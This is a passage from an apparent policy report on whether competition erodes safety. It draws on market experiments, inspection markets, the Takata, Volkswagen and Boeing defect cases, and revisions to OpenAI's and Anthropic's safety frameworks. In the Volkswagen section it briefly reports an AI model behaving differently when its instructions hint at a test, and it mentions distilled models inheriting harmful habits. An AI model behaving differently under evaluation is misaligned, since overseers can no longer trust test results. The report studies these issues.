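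Without labels, participants overestimated the number of lemons when there were few and underestimated it when there were many. Their estimates hardly improved with experience, even though they saw after every round whether the answer had been right. Buyers in Akerlof's model know the average quality of what is on sale and refuse to overpay for it, but these participants kept using AI quite often even when nine out of ten systems were worse than guessing. This behavior makes it easier for careless sellers to stay in business.

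Another 30 people got complete information in the market with nine lemons, so they could always identify the one good system. They answered about three more of every ten questions correctly than people without labels. But they used AI for only 58% of their decisions, so they got about five fewer answers right over the 30 rounds than they could have. A safe developer may therefore gain less from complete disclosure than it should, if some customers distrust all AI or prefer to decide for themselves.

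This experiment measures how well buyers can discipline a market. Its sellers were simulated, with fixed quality and prices, so it can't show whether a seller facing such buyers would improve its product, cut corners or leave the market.

### Liability and competition among sellers

*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) reports a laboratory experiment with 936 participants that studied how people behave as sellers of credence goods. These are goods and services, such as car repairs and medical treatment, where the seller knows better than the customer what the customer needs. A mechanic can do too little to fix the fault, or do more than necessary and charge for it. Buying an AI model for a hospital is somewhat similar, since the developer may know much better than the hospital how much testing that use requires.

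The experiment compared four possible remedies: liability (the seller has to provide something good enough to solve the problem), verifiability (the customer can see what the seller provided), reputation, and competition between sellers. In theory, either liability or verifiability should be enough to make the market efficient, but in the experiment liability had a large effect and verifiability had at most a small one. Letting sellers build a reputation also made little difference.

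Competition lowered prices and raised the amount of trade to its maximum, but where sellers weren't liable, it didn't make the market more efficient. This counts against the hope that competition alone will produce a race to the top when buyers can't judge what they need. Customers did gain from lower prices, and sellers served more of them, so the result isn't evidence of a race to the bottom either.

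The weak effect of verifiability is perhaps the more awkward result for AI policy, because many proposals rely on showing buyers what a developer did. The strong effect of liability is encouraging, but it is much harder for a court to impose a duty to provide adequate quality than it is for an experimenter.

### From players to companies

Of these experiments, only the one by Dulleck and colleagues compared markets with and without competition. Every player in the race game and every bidding agent had a rival. El and Zou trained their models to please an audience, which a monopolist might also want to do. None of the AI experiments can therefore establish that competition made anyone less careful or less honest.

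The race game also made cutting safety unusually visible. After each round, players saw their rival's choice and the risk the rival had built up. When a company drops a test in private, its competitors have no such clear information to respond to. The game's risk also fell only on the player who took it. If Unsafe moves could hurt customers or strangers, people might be more careful, or they might be less careful because somebody else would bear the loss.

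The size of the prize also matters. In a typical race, two Safe players earned nine points each from their moves and competed for a prize of 100, so finishing slightly ahead was worth far more than anything else. People disagree about whether coming first is worth that much to an AI company. This is one of the main points in dispute, and the experiment can't help settle it because it assumes that coming first is worth that much.

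Finally, the players were individuals making quick decisions for a few pounds. In a company, the engineer who knows about a defect, the manager who wants to meet a release date and the lawyer who worries about a lawsuit are usually different people. Any of them might stop a dangerous release, or fail to pass on a warning. Studying how such people affect a release requires records from real firms, where competition varies for reasons researchers don't control.

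## Measured effects of competition on inspection and safety in other industries

Economists have studied the effects of competition in several markets where some firms face many more rivals than others, or where competition changed at a known time. Some of the best studies are about inspectors, who decide whether a car, a factory or a bond is good enough. An AI developer does a similar job when it decides whether its own model is safe enough to release.

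### Garages that pass more cars

New York State licenses private garages to test cars' emissions and fixes the price of the test, so garages can't compete by charging less. Most drivers want a pass. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year. Losing a customer is serious for a garage because a test costs $11 or $27, depending on the area, while servicing and repairs on a single car can bring in over $2,000 a year.

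Bennett and colleagues counted each garage's rivals within 0.2 miles and compared pass rates for cars of the same make and model, adjusting for age, mileage, area and year. Each additional rival raised a car's chance of passing by 0.09 percentage points. Since 93% of cars passed anyway, this means each rival led garages to pass slightly more than one in every hundred cars they would otherwise have failed. The researchers estimate that at least 39,000 more tests would have ended in failure if no garage had had a rival within 0.2 miles.

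An extra rival raised the pass rate of cars from model years 1996 to 2000 by 0.25 points and had almost no effect on newer cars. This is the best evidence against innocent explanations for the higher pass rates in busy areas, such as better mechanics. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes shortly before the test, but this also resets the car's self-checks. The test allows two unfinished self-checks on the older cars and only one on newer ones, so the trick works better on older cars. However, older cars also fail more often, which leaves more room for leniency of any kind.

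A second check is weaker evidence for the role of competition than Bennett and colleagues suggest. Some garages test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, and have no customers to lose. Their pass rates didn't rise with the number of garages nearby, which the researchers take as evidence that competition explains the main result. But they estimate that these pass rates fell by about 0.8 points for each neighbour, roughly nine times the main effect and in the opposite direction. If neighbours mattered only as competitors, the pass rates should not have changed. Something else about crowded locations seems to affect the results, and it may affect ordinary garages too. The researchers warn that they can't definitively call the main effect causal.

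New garages responded more strongly to competition, and their pass rates rose by 0.29 points per rival, against 0.07 for established garages. The study describes new garages as leading the race to the bottom, but their pass rates started almost a full point lower. By these estimates, a new garage was stricter than an established one until it had more than four rivals within 0.2 miles, and the average number of rivals was 1.6. The study also doesn't track how one garage responds when a neighbour becomes more lenient. Its results would look much the same if each garage merely expected its neighbours to be lenient.

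A study described in Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* linked fiercer competition among car makers to more cheating on emissions. The study measured competition by each maker's market share and by the number of similar models a buyer could choose.

### A third rating agency

A credit rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. The borrower usually pays for the rating and prefers a high one, while investors use it for free and want it to be accurate. Two agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's, long dominated the business. Then another agency, Fitch, increased its share of bond ratings in the typical industry from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007.

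Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) used this difference to study how the two older agencies responded. When Fitch's share was 14 percentage points higher, about one company in five had a rating one step higher, such as A instead of A−. Comparing each company only with itself over time and adjusting for its finances reduced the figure to about one in nine, with weaker statistical evidence. For individual bonds it was about one in 17.

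The ratings also became less informative, so careful investors could not simply allow for a uniform rise. In one analysis, when Fitch's share was low, companies with a "speculative" rating were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those with a safer "investment grade" rating, compared with only 2.2 times when its share was high. The older agencies' ratings also became a worse guide to the interest rates that investors demanded.

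Becker and Milbourn's preferred explanation is that accuracy is an investment in reputation. Agencies may rate a bond 10 or 20 years before it matures, so the reward for being careful can take a long time to arrive. If competition reduces the profits an agency can expect by then, the agency has less incentive to be careful now. Becker and Milbourn contrast this with stock analysts, since another study found that competition helped in their case. Analysts make short-term predictions, and the investors who use those predictions indirectly pay for them.

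The main doubt is whether something else caused both Fitch's growth and the worse ratings. For example, Fitch might have gained most in industries where defaults were hard to predict. Becker and Milbourn found that companies' accounts predicted default no worse in the industries where Fitch gained most, which counts against this explanation. Fitch's growth also was not clearly related to an industry's profits or its demand for debt. But their conclusion is contested. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, re-examined it alongside the opposing view that agencies won't risk their reputations by inflating ratings.

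Competition has had mixed effects on ratings of government debt. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers 2000 to 2016, found that the two biggest agencies gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ones after a smaller agency, DBRS, did. The DBRS result is odd because DBRS itself seems to have used lenient ratings to win business. The study also found that regulatory pressure weakened any tendency to inflate ratings for market share.

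### Who chooses the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting factories must submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, whom they choose and pay themselves. The state could strip dishonest auditors of their licences, and no audit firm could inspect the same plant for more than three years in a row. Despite these safeguards, plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, often less than it cost to take and analyse the samples, so some auditors were probably not measuring anything.

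Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system in a two-year randomised trial with the state's pollution regulator. It covered 473 plants. About half kept the old system, and the rest got a new one:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
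- Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, the more accurate auditors earned more.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in the air, but only 41% met it in repeat measurements. Of the auditors' readings, 73% were just below the limit (between 75% and 100% of it), compared with 19% of the repeat measurements.

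Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings across all pollutants as within the limit. Under the new system, plants no longer chose or paid their auditors, and somebody checked the auditors' work. This cut false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at the plants in the new one, so better auditors can't explain the result.

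Actual pollution fell too. About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system polluted 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings vary) less than the comparison plants. The difference depends partly on a few very dirty comparison plants, and it drops to 0.11 if the most extreme 1% of readings are capped. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

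The dirtiest plants improved most, while the share of pollution readings within the limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished violations. It threatened to close a plant or cut off its power in over 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where pollution was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest reports therefore reduced pollution mainly at plants that had reason to fear punishment.

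The plants got all parts of the new system at once, so the trial can't show which part mattered most. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect pay, so the bonus probably helped. The trial also lasted only two years, and the researchers acknowledge that the colleges might eventually collude with the auditors.

The trial stopped auditors from winning these plants' business with a low price and a favourable report, which was enough in this market to remove most of the false reports. It didn't vary the number of competing auditors, so it is not a direct test of competition.

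### Hospitals and airlines

Competition between English hospitals seems to have had the opposite effect. In 2006 the National Health Service began requiring family doctors to offer patients a choice of five hospitals. By then it had largely replaced negotiated prices with a fixed price for each treatment. Hospitals could no longer compete on price, but they could earn more by attracting more patients.

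In *Death by Market Power*, Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper (2013) compared how outcomes changed after the reform at hospitals with few and many potential rivals, since a hospital with no others nearby faced little new competition. They conclude that competition saved lives without raising costs. In the 2011 version, which used data from 160 hospitals, they also found shorter stays. Before the reform, death rates adjusted for the severity of patients' illnesses were higher where hospitals had more rivals, but afterwards they were lower.

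The effect on any one patient was small. According to a summary of the 2011 version of Gaynor and colleagues' paper, a modest rise in market concentration (less competition) was associated with a heart attack death rate about 2.5% higher. About 7% of heart attack patients aged 35 to 74 died within 30 days, so this amounts to roughly two more deaths per thousand patients.

Other government reforms at around the same time make the result less certain. From 2004, for example, the government gave successful hospitals more control over their money. If this helped hospitals in cities more than isolated ones, some of the improvement attributed to competition could be due to that reform. American studies of hospitals with fixed prices mostly agree with the English result, but Gaynor and colleagues cite one from the Los Angeles area in which patients with heart attacks or pneumonia were more likely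 to die where hospitals had more rivals.

In 1978 the United States began to let airlines set their own fares and choose their routes. Critics feared that airlines would cut spending on maintenance, but accident rates continued to fall. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) studied 35 American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that less profitable airlines tended to have more accidents and other safety incidents, especially among the smaller carriers. Competition could therefore make financially weak airlines less safe even while flying as a whole becomes safer. But poor management might cause both losses and accidents, and accidents are so rare that it is hard to measure what affects them.

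### What customers want and can see

The clearest difference between these markets is who suffers when quality is poor:

| Market | What the customer wants | Who suffers from poor quality | What more competition went with |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Emissions tests** | A pass | People who breathe the air | More cars passing |
| **Company credit ratings** | A high rating | Investors | Higher and less accurate ratings |
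| **English hospitals after 2006** | Good treatment | The patient | Fewer deaths |

Fixed prices alone can't explain the hospitals' better result, since New York also fixed the price of an emissions test. When prices are fixed, firms compete on whatever else their customers care about. Patients care about survival, among other things, while many drivers want a passing certificate even if their car should fail.

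Customers also need some way to recognise quality. The English reform gave patients information about waiting times, and from 2007 a government website published hospitals' risk-adjusted death rates. Investors had to wait years to find out whether a credit rating was accurate. Competition is therefore most likely to do harm where customers want leniency or can't judge quality. The evidence that it helps is strongest where customers want quality, can partly see it, and pay a fixed price or nothing.

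Askell and colleagues argue that AI customers can't inspect what they buy. If so, the AI market lacks one of the conditions that may have helped English hospitals. It also lacks fixed prices, because AI companies set their own.

Outside auditors could give AI customers some of the missing information, but the Gujarat trial suggests that who hires them matters a great deal. Duflo and colleagues believe that poor incentives to tell the truth exist in every market for outside audits, and in every such market they knew of, the audited firm hired its own auditor. Aviation is a more encouraging precedent. Flying became safer after airline deregulation in 1978, even though passengers couldn't inspect an aircraft's software or maintenance either. But the government deregulated only fares and routes, and kept its safety rules for airlines.

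## Three concealed defects: airbags, diesel engines and the Boeing 737 MAX

Criminal investigations often reveal who inside a firm knew about a defect and what they decided to do about it, which statistics on pass rates and defaults don't record. Prosecutors can read old emails and make a company sign an account of the facts, as Takata, Volkswagen and Boeing each did. These accounts are good evidence of what happened, since the admissions were expensive, but weaker evidence of why, because a prosecutor has to prove deceit and has little reason to study the market.

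### Takata's cheaper airbag

An airbag fills with gas from an inflator, a small metal canister in which a propellant burns within a fraction of a second. In the late 1990s the Japanese supplier Takata began developing inflators that used ammonium nitrate, a cheap propellant that moisture and temperature changes can make unstable. The propellant may then burn too fast and burst the canister, throwing pieces of metal at the driver or passenger.

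Takata badly needed a successful product. *The quest to save a few dollars per air bag* (Anchorage Daily News, 2016), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, reports that Takata's earlier airbags inflated too forcefully and were linked to at least 40 eye injuries, and that explosions at its American inflator plant in 1997 had forced it to buy inflators from competitors. The new design was up to 30% cheaper per unit, a saving of several dollars. Linda Rink, then a senior scientist at the Swedish-American company Autoliv, said General Motors told Autoliv, its existing supplier, to match the price or risk losing the business.

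Chemists at Autoliv, a competitor of Takata, took Takata's airbags apart and tested a copy of the inflator, which blew their test equipment to pieces. They refused to use ammonium nitrate, the compound in its propellant. Another competitor, TRW, used it for a few years, but freeze-dried the propellant, added a pressure release valve and welded the canister more carefully to keep moisture out. The product wasn't cost-effective with these safeguards, and TRW stopped using ammonium nitrate in 2006.

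Neither rival copied Takata, although a large customer directly pressed one of them to do so. Several carmakers that bought from Autoliv were less careful and started using Takata's airbags as well. By 2015 Takata had over 20% of the world market.

The account of Autoliv's refusal comes from former employees recalling events almost 20 years earlier, and Autoliv wouldn't comment on its dealings with carmakers. The scientists understood that Autoliv had warned other carmakers. Honda, Mitsubishi and Toyota said they had found no relevant information from that period, and Honda added that nobody in the industry understood the risk in the late 1990s. By 2004, however, the carmakers' own technical consortium was requiring extra stability tests specifically for ammonium nitrate inflators, though apparently nobody enforced the requirement.

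Carmakers relied on test reports that Takata wrote. In the US Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*, Takata admitted that it had known since about 2000 that some of its airbag inflators did not meet customers' specifications and that some had ruptured in tests. Three executives routinely discussed removing or altering bad results, which they called "XX-ing" the data. In 2005 one of them wrote that they had "no choice" but to send a customer manipulated data. The agreement attributes the falsification to failing tests and "immovable production deadlines".

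Workers at a plant in Georgia also cheated on leak tests, according to a former Takata engineer whose account appears in the Anchorage Daily News reprint. They tested each inflator by putting a little helium in it and checking whether any escaped. When an inflator leaked, they retested it until no helium was left to escape, then gave it a new bar code so that nobody could trace the earlier failures. When the engineer questioned this in 2001, his bosses told him not to come to any more meetings.

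Inflators began rupturing on the road in about 2008, and Honda issued its first recall that year. Other carmakers didn't issue recalls until 2013. Senior Takata executives had learned of at least some of the falsified reports by 2009, but the company disciplined nobody until 2015, and the people most involved kept their jobs or were promoted.

Honest reports might not have revealed the exact fault. Most of the false data concerned the pressure and gases that test inflators produced, whereas the deadly ruptures came largely from years of heat and humidity. Takata told Congress that the carmakers had not anticipated this in their specifications. But it admitted in the plea agreement that if its customers had seen the true results, they would have demanded a repair or refused the airbags.

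PropertyCasualty360's *Takata's guilty plea accepted for deadly air bag fraud* (2017) reported at least 17 deaths worldwide and projected that the recall would exceed 100 million airbags. bad.technology's *Takata Airbag Inflators Spray Shrapnel at Drivers* gives a later count of at least 27 deaths and over 400 injuries, with between 67 and 100 million inflators recalled.

Takata agreed to pay $1 billion: $850 million to carmakers, $125 million to injured people and a $25 million fine. Sentencing guidelines called for a fine of at least $771 million, but the company couldn't afford that as well as the compensation, and it filed for bankruptcy the same year. Askell and colleagues describe this weakness of liability, which leaves a company with little reason to worry about losses larger than it can pay.

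### Volkswagen's software

Volkswagen wanted to sell many more diesel cars in the United States, where limits on nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful exhaust gases, became much stricter with the 2007 model year. According to its plea agreement with the US Department of Justice, supervisors in engine development realised in 2006 that they couldn't design a diesel that met the limits and also attracted enough customers. The pressure came from what buyers wanted, the stricter limits and the company's own plan to grow. The agreement doesn't mention a rival undercutting Volkswagen.

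The official emissions test put a car on rollers and ran it through a published sequence of speeds. Volkswagen's engineers borrowed an idea from Audi, which belongs to the same group, and wrote software that recognised the sequence. The car cleaned its exhaust properly during a test but much less on the road, where it sometimes emitted 35 times the legal limit.

In cars with larger engines, Audi's version of the software used less AdBlue, a mixture of urea and water injected into the exhaust to break down nitrogen oxides. Using enough AdBlue would have required either more frequent refills or a bigger tank, which would have made the trunk smaller. Buyers would have noticed either change, whereas most of the extra pollution was breathed by other people.

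Engineers objected more than once:

- In May 2006 one of them warned colleagues by email that the Audi function existed purely to beat the test and "absolutely" could not go into the American cars.
- That autumn others took their objections to the head of engine development for the brand. He decided to go ahead and told them, in substance, not to get caught.
- In 2012 engineers suspected that some cars were breaking down because they were stuck in test mode on the road. They explained the software to two supervisors, who told them to destroy the document they had used.

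The engineers then made the deception more precise. Nobody turns the steering wheel while a car is being tested on rollers, so new software used the angle of the wheel to detect a test. Volkswagen installed it in customers' cars during maintenance and described it as an improvement. Barkett and colleagues apply to AI companies the theory that people slowly stop seeing a defect as a defect. The theory fits this case badly, because the engineers knew what the software was for and supervisors overruled them.

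Researchers at West Virginia University found the problem by measuring the emissions of three diesel cars on ordinary roads. Two of the cars, both Volkswagens, emitted up to about 40 times the limit. Volkswagen learned of the results in March 2014 and spent more than a year giving regulators false explanations, such as unusual driving patterns. It stopped only after they threatened not to approve its 2016 models, and even then the first disclosure, in August 2015, came from an employee who ignored his supervisors' instructions.

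About 590,000 cars in the United States contained the software, according to the US Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. Volkswagen agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal fine and a $1.5 billion civil settlement.

An AI model can also behave differently when something in its instructions suggests a test, as in the small experiment with Fable 5.2. Unlike AI developers, Volkswagen's engineers wrote their test detector on purpose. Tests that resemble ordinary use would help in both cases.

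### An agreement to compete less

Carmakers other than Volkswagen also sold dirty diesels. Alé-Chilet, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Colluding against Environmental Regulation*, used road tests of cars sold in Europe between 2007 and 2018. On average, the diesels emitted three times the legal limit for nitrogen oxides, and more than 70% of them exceeded it. Part of the explanation is that three of the largest makers had an agreement, so this was not simply a race to the bottom.

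The European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021) found that, from June 2009 to October 2014, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group coordinated their AdBlue tank sizes and the distance a car could travel between refills, and exchanged estimates of how much AdBlue their cars would use. The fines came to €875 million, according to CleanTechnica's *European Commission Fines Car Manufacturers €875 Million For Antitrust Violations*, a reprint of the Commission's announcement. Daimler paid no fine because it had revealed the cartel.

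The Commission accused the three carmakers of avoiding competition to clean exhaust better than the law required, even though they had the technology to do so. It didn't accuse them of agreeing to cheat on tests. PBS's *EU fines German car makers 1 billion over emission collusion* reports that this was the first case in which the Commission fined companies for colluding to hold back technology rather than for something like price fixing.

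BMW disputes that the agreement affected its cars. In *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers*, its spokesman Rebstock writes that BMW fitted tanks well above the agreed size and that the Commission recognised this. He also points out that the Commission dropped its most serious charges, including one about software to restrict AdBlue. BMW nevertheless accepted a fine of €372.8 million, and Volkswagen's fine was about €502 million.

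Alé-Chilet and colleagues think the agreement did more damage than the Commission had to prove. They calculate that the average tank held 16 litres, 13 litres too few for the car to meet the limit. An extra litre cost about €42, so a large enough tank would have added roughly €550 to the cost of a car. Buyers would also have been willing to pay €231 to keep the trunk space it took up.

A firm can save this money by breaking the rule alone, but the paper gives three reasons why acting with competitors can reduce the expected punishment. If a regulator catches several firms together, each may get a smaller fine and suffer less damage to its reputation. A competitor that is also breaking the rule is less likely to report anyone. And a small tank looks less suspicious when other cars have one too, while a government may hesitate to punish a large part of an important industry. The researchers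 estimate that acting together lowered the three makers' expected penalties by at least €69 million to €345 million. Makers and buyers gained from the smaller tanks, but after accounting for pollution, society had a net loss of between €1.57 billion and €5.57 billion.

The paper's two methods give different answers about how clean the cars would have been if the three carmakers had competed. The first uses the choices of carmakers outside the agreement to infer what the three would have done independently, and finds that the whole industry would have obeyed the limit. The second starts from descriptive evidence about the case and assumes that the industry would have broken the limit anyway, and that the agreement made its members' cars even dirtier.

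By either method, the agreement lowered standards in a different way from a race to the bottom. In a race, firms end up with less safety than they would jointly choose, but these firms jointly chose the lower standard, and most of the victims were outsiders.

That is a problem for anyone who hopes that AI companies will cooperate to end a race, because companies that can agree to test more can also agree to test less. The Commission's letter suggests how acceptable cooperation might be distinguished from harmful cooperation, because it lists agreements between the same carmakers that the Commission saw no reason to investigate further. The carmakers had standardised the filler neck of the tank so that any bottle would fit, and they had jointly set minimum quality requirements for some parts. Those minimums left each carmaker free to compete by demanding more, whereas the agreement on tanks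 discouraged them from competing to do better.

### Boeing's unmentioned software

In late 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its most popular short-haul aircraft with more efficient engines. Boeing responded with the 737 MAX, which put new engines on a design that regulators had first certified in 1967. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes heavy pressure to compete with the A320neo, which led Boeing to cut costs and protect its schedule. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report after an 18-month investigation.

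An airline that already flew 737s would save a lot of money if its pilots could switch to the MAX after a short computer course, with no simulator training. Boeing made this a design goal. It promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), required simulator training. Anything that made the MAX seem different to fly therefore threatened sales.

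The 737 MAX's new, larger engines changed how the aircraft handled in some situations. Boeing compensated with MCAS, software that automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor showed it was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. If that sensor failed, the software could repeatedly push the nose down while the pilots tried to pull it up.

Boeing rejected a cockpit light to indicate MCAS, and references to the software were removed from the material given to pilots. The House report also describes a simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation and called the result catastrophic. Boeing didn't share this with the FAA, whose guidance assumed that pilots would react within four seconds.

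The criminal case was narrower. In its agreement with Boeing, the US Department of Justice (2021) describes how two of the company's technical pilots deceived the FAA group that decides how much training pilots need. By late 2016 they knew that MCAS could act at much lower speeds than the group believed, and they didn't correct the group's mistake. The group left MCAS out of its report and didn't require simulator training.

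On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board. Pilots around the world then learned that MCAS existed, but the aircraft kept flying while Boeing worked on a repair. This disclosure was not enough to prevent a second crash on March 10, 2019, when an Ethiopian Airlines MAX went down six minutes after takeoff, killing another 157 people.

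Who was responsible inside Boeing remains disputed. The 2021 agreement attributed the deception to the two pilots and said senior management hadn't helped with it. A jury acquitted one of them of fraud in 2022, and prosecutors never charged the other. The House report blames the company much more broadly. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists production pressure and a "culture of concealment" among the five main factors the report identified. The report also found that the chief project engineer approved MCAS without fully understanding it. If so, some of the silence arose because knowledge was scattered among people who never put it together. That is closer to the drift Barkett and colleagues describe than anything at Volkswagen was.

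Both Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the aircraft's certification complied with the rules. The House report says this may be true and cites it as evidence that the rules were bad. The government had kept its safety rules when it let airlines compete on fares, but those rules did little here because the FAA delegated much of the checking to Boeing's own employees.

Boeing agreed in 2021 to pay more than $2.5 billion. AIN's *Boeing To Pay $2.5 billion in Penalties for 737 Max Misdeeds* (2021) breaks this down into $1.77 billion for airlines, $500 million for victims' families and a fine of $243.6 million. As in Takata's settlement, most of the money went to the businesses that had bought the product. (Families could also sue.)

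The prosecution then went on for years without a conviction. The US Department of Justice decided that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement by failing to run a proper compliance programme. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the deal. Wicho (2025) reports in *Boeing se libra, probablemente para siempre, del juicio* that the judge dismissed the case in November 2025 at the government's request, although he disagreed with the government's decision to drop it.

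The civil cases lasted longer. In August 2026 Boeing admitted full responsibility for the Ethiopian crash in open court, according to Finn (2026), in *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash*. Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash* covers a jury's award to the family of an engineer killed in that crash. A month later, Ryan (2026), in *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin*, reported that a $444.5 million fund for the estates of all 346 victims would soon start paying out, more than seven years after the second crash.

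### Which links the cases support

| Link | Takata | Volkswagen | Boeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Competition leads a firm to weaken a safeguard** | Supported | Partly: the pressure came from buyers and a strict rule | Supported |
| **The firm gains** | Supported, until the recalls | Supported, until 2015 | Supported, until the crashes |
| **Rivals follow** | Contradicted by Autoliv and TRW | Unclear: most diesels broke the limit, but three large makers had colluded | No evidence that Airbus did |
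| **The firm conceals the defect** | Supported: false test data | Supported: false tests and explanations | Supported: silence towards pilots, deception of the FAA |
| **The defect spreads** | Supported: 17 carmakers used the airbags in the US | Supported: the software passed from Audi to Volkswagen and into later models | Supported: airlines and pilots inherited it |

The three cases give the least support to the third link, which is the one that makes the scenario a race. Boeing was reacting to a competitor, but Airbus had fitted better engines. Autoliv's situation was closer to the scenario, since its rival was cheaper *because* its product was less safe. Autoliv could discover this by buying the product and taking it apart. An AI company can query a competitor's model as much as it likes, but it usually can't inspect the model's internals or see which tests the competitor skipped.

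Takata is the best precedent for how defects pass from a supplier to the firms that use its products. The carmakers had engineers, written specifications and a strong interest in avoiding recalls, but they still depended on Takata's account of its own tests. A small business that builds on an AI model is in a weaker position to check its supplier's claims than Honda was.

These three cases are famous because they went wrong, so they don't show how often competition leads to concealed defects. If nine out of ten large engineering projects faced serious pressure from competitors and deadlines, and that pressure had no effect on safety, there would still be a 73% chance that three failures picked at random had all faced it. Testing whether pressure matters would require comparing these cases with projects that faced the same pressure and turned out well, or with failures at firms that faced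 none. Projects that turn out well rarely leave a court record, and Autoliv's refusal became public only because Takata's airbags killed people.

Hindsight also makes the warnings look clearer. Investigators who know which part failed can search hundreds of thousands of pages for an engineer who worried about it, but the files on many safe products probably contain similar warnings.

But selection can also make the problem look smaller than it is. Volkswagen's software went undetected for years and came to light after a few researchers put measuring equipment in three cars, so other defects may have escaped notice. Prosecutors also need a lie they can prove, so their cases contain a lot of misreporting and very little simple failure to test, because a company that never ran a test has no results to falsify and no incriminating emails about them.

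## How AI companies have changed their safeguards under competition

In September 2023 Anthropic published the first safety framework, a policy that sets out which tests and safeguards a model needs before the company develops it further or releases it. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar policies, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research group GovAI. The companies wrote these rules themselves and can rewrite them. Each new version has a date and usually a stated reason, so the frameworks are a useful record of how the safeguards companies promise have changed. However, a company can weaken its safeguards in practice without changing its framework.

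### Permission to follow a careless rival

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers dangers on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Under it, OpenAI tracks dangerous abilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI research. A model with "High" ability in any of these areas needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" ability also needs them during development.

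This version, dated April 15, 2025, also has an exception. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and it may then lower them only if it:

- judges that doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,
- publicly acknowledges the change, and
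- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to back this up.

OpenAI's public announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), discloses the exception and its main conditions. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, collected some hostile reactions. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, said the race to the bottom was speeding up. Goldman and Kahn's own summary, that OpenAI would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one, leaves out most of the conditions.

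The conditions limit how far safeguards can fall. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards score 8 out of 10 and a careless rival releases a dangerous model with a score of 3. OpenAI may drop to just above 3 but no lower, so two companies with this rule can't keep undercutting each other. Yet every company that follows the rule could end up just above 3. The condition about overall risk may not prevent this, because each company judges only its own contribution. If the careless model creates a 10% chance of disaster and each further model adds one percentage point, five companies could each consider their added risk negligible and together raise the total to about 15%.

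Rivals also affect OpenAI's ordinary release decisions. The internal group that judges whether safeguards are sufficient considers, among other things, the risk that other companies' models already pose. The framework doesn't require OpenAI to disclose publicly when that risk changes a decision.

Anthropic, which has a stronger reputation for caution than OpenAI, gave itself such an option earlier. Its original policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". According to Williams and Freund, the second version, in October 2024, widened this to cover cases where any developer passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic reasoned that its own addition to the risk would then be small. It promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act, but its clause was looser than OpenAI's because it didn't promise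 to stay safer than the rival. Anthropic also made the change more quietly than OpenAI did. The clause is in a footnote, which also appears in the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, and the October 2024 change log doesn't mention that the clause was widened.

OpenAI had evidently read Anthropic's updated policy, because it cites that policy as a parallel for two new kinds of internal report. OpenAI may also have borrowed the idea of the exception from Anthropic, but it doesn't say so.

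Another change in April 2025 seems to have less to do with rivals. OpenAI removed persuasion, such as mass political manipulation, from the list of dangers in its safety framework. It announced the change and explained that persuasion didn't meet its new criteria for severe harm. A safety researcher from outside OpenAI told Goldman and Kahn that this seemed reasonable, partly because the risk is hard to test before release.

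The other change is in a footnote. If a model is below the High level, versions that OpenAI fine-tunes or distils from it ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless the company has reason to think they have become much more capable. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", and the announcement doesn't mention this change. In the distillation experiments described earlier, student models picked up harmful habits with no sign of a jump in ability, so a rule based only on capability gains could miss them. OpenAI's other safety work, which covers less severe harms, might still catch them.

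### Shorter tests and missing system cards

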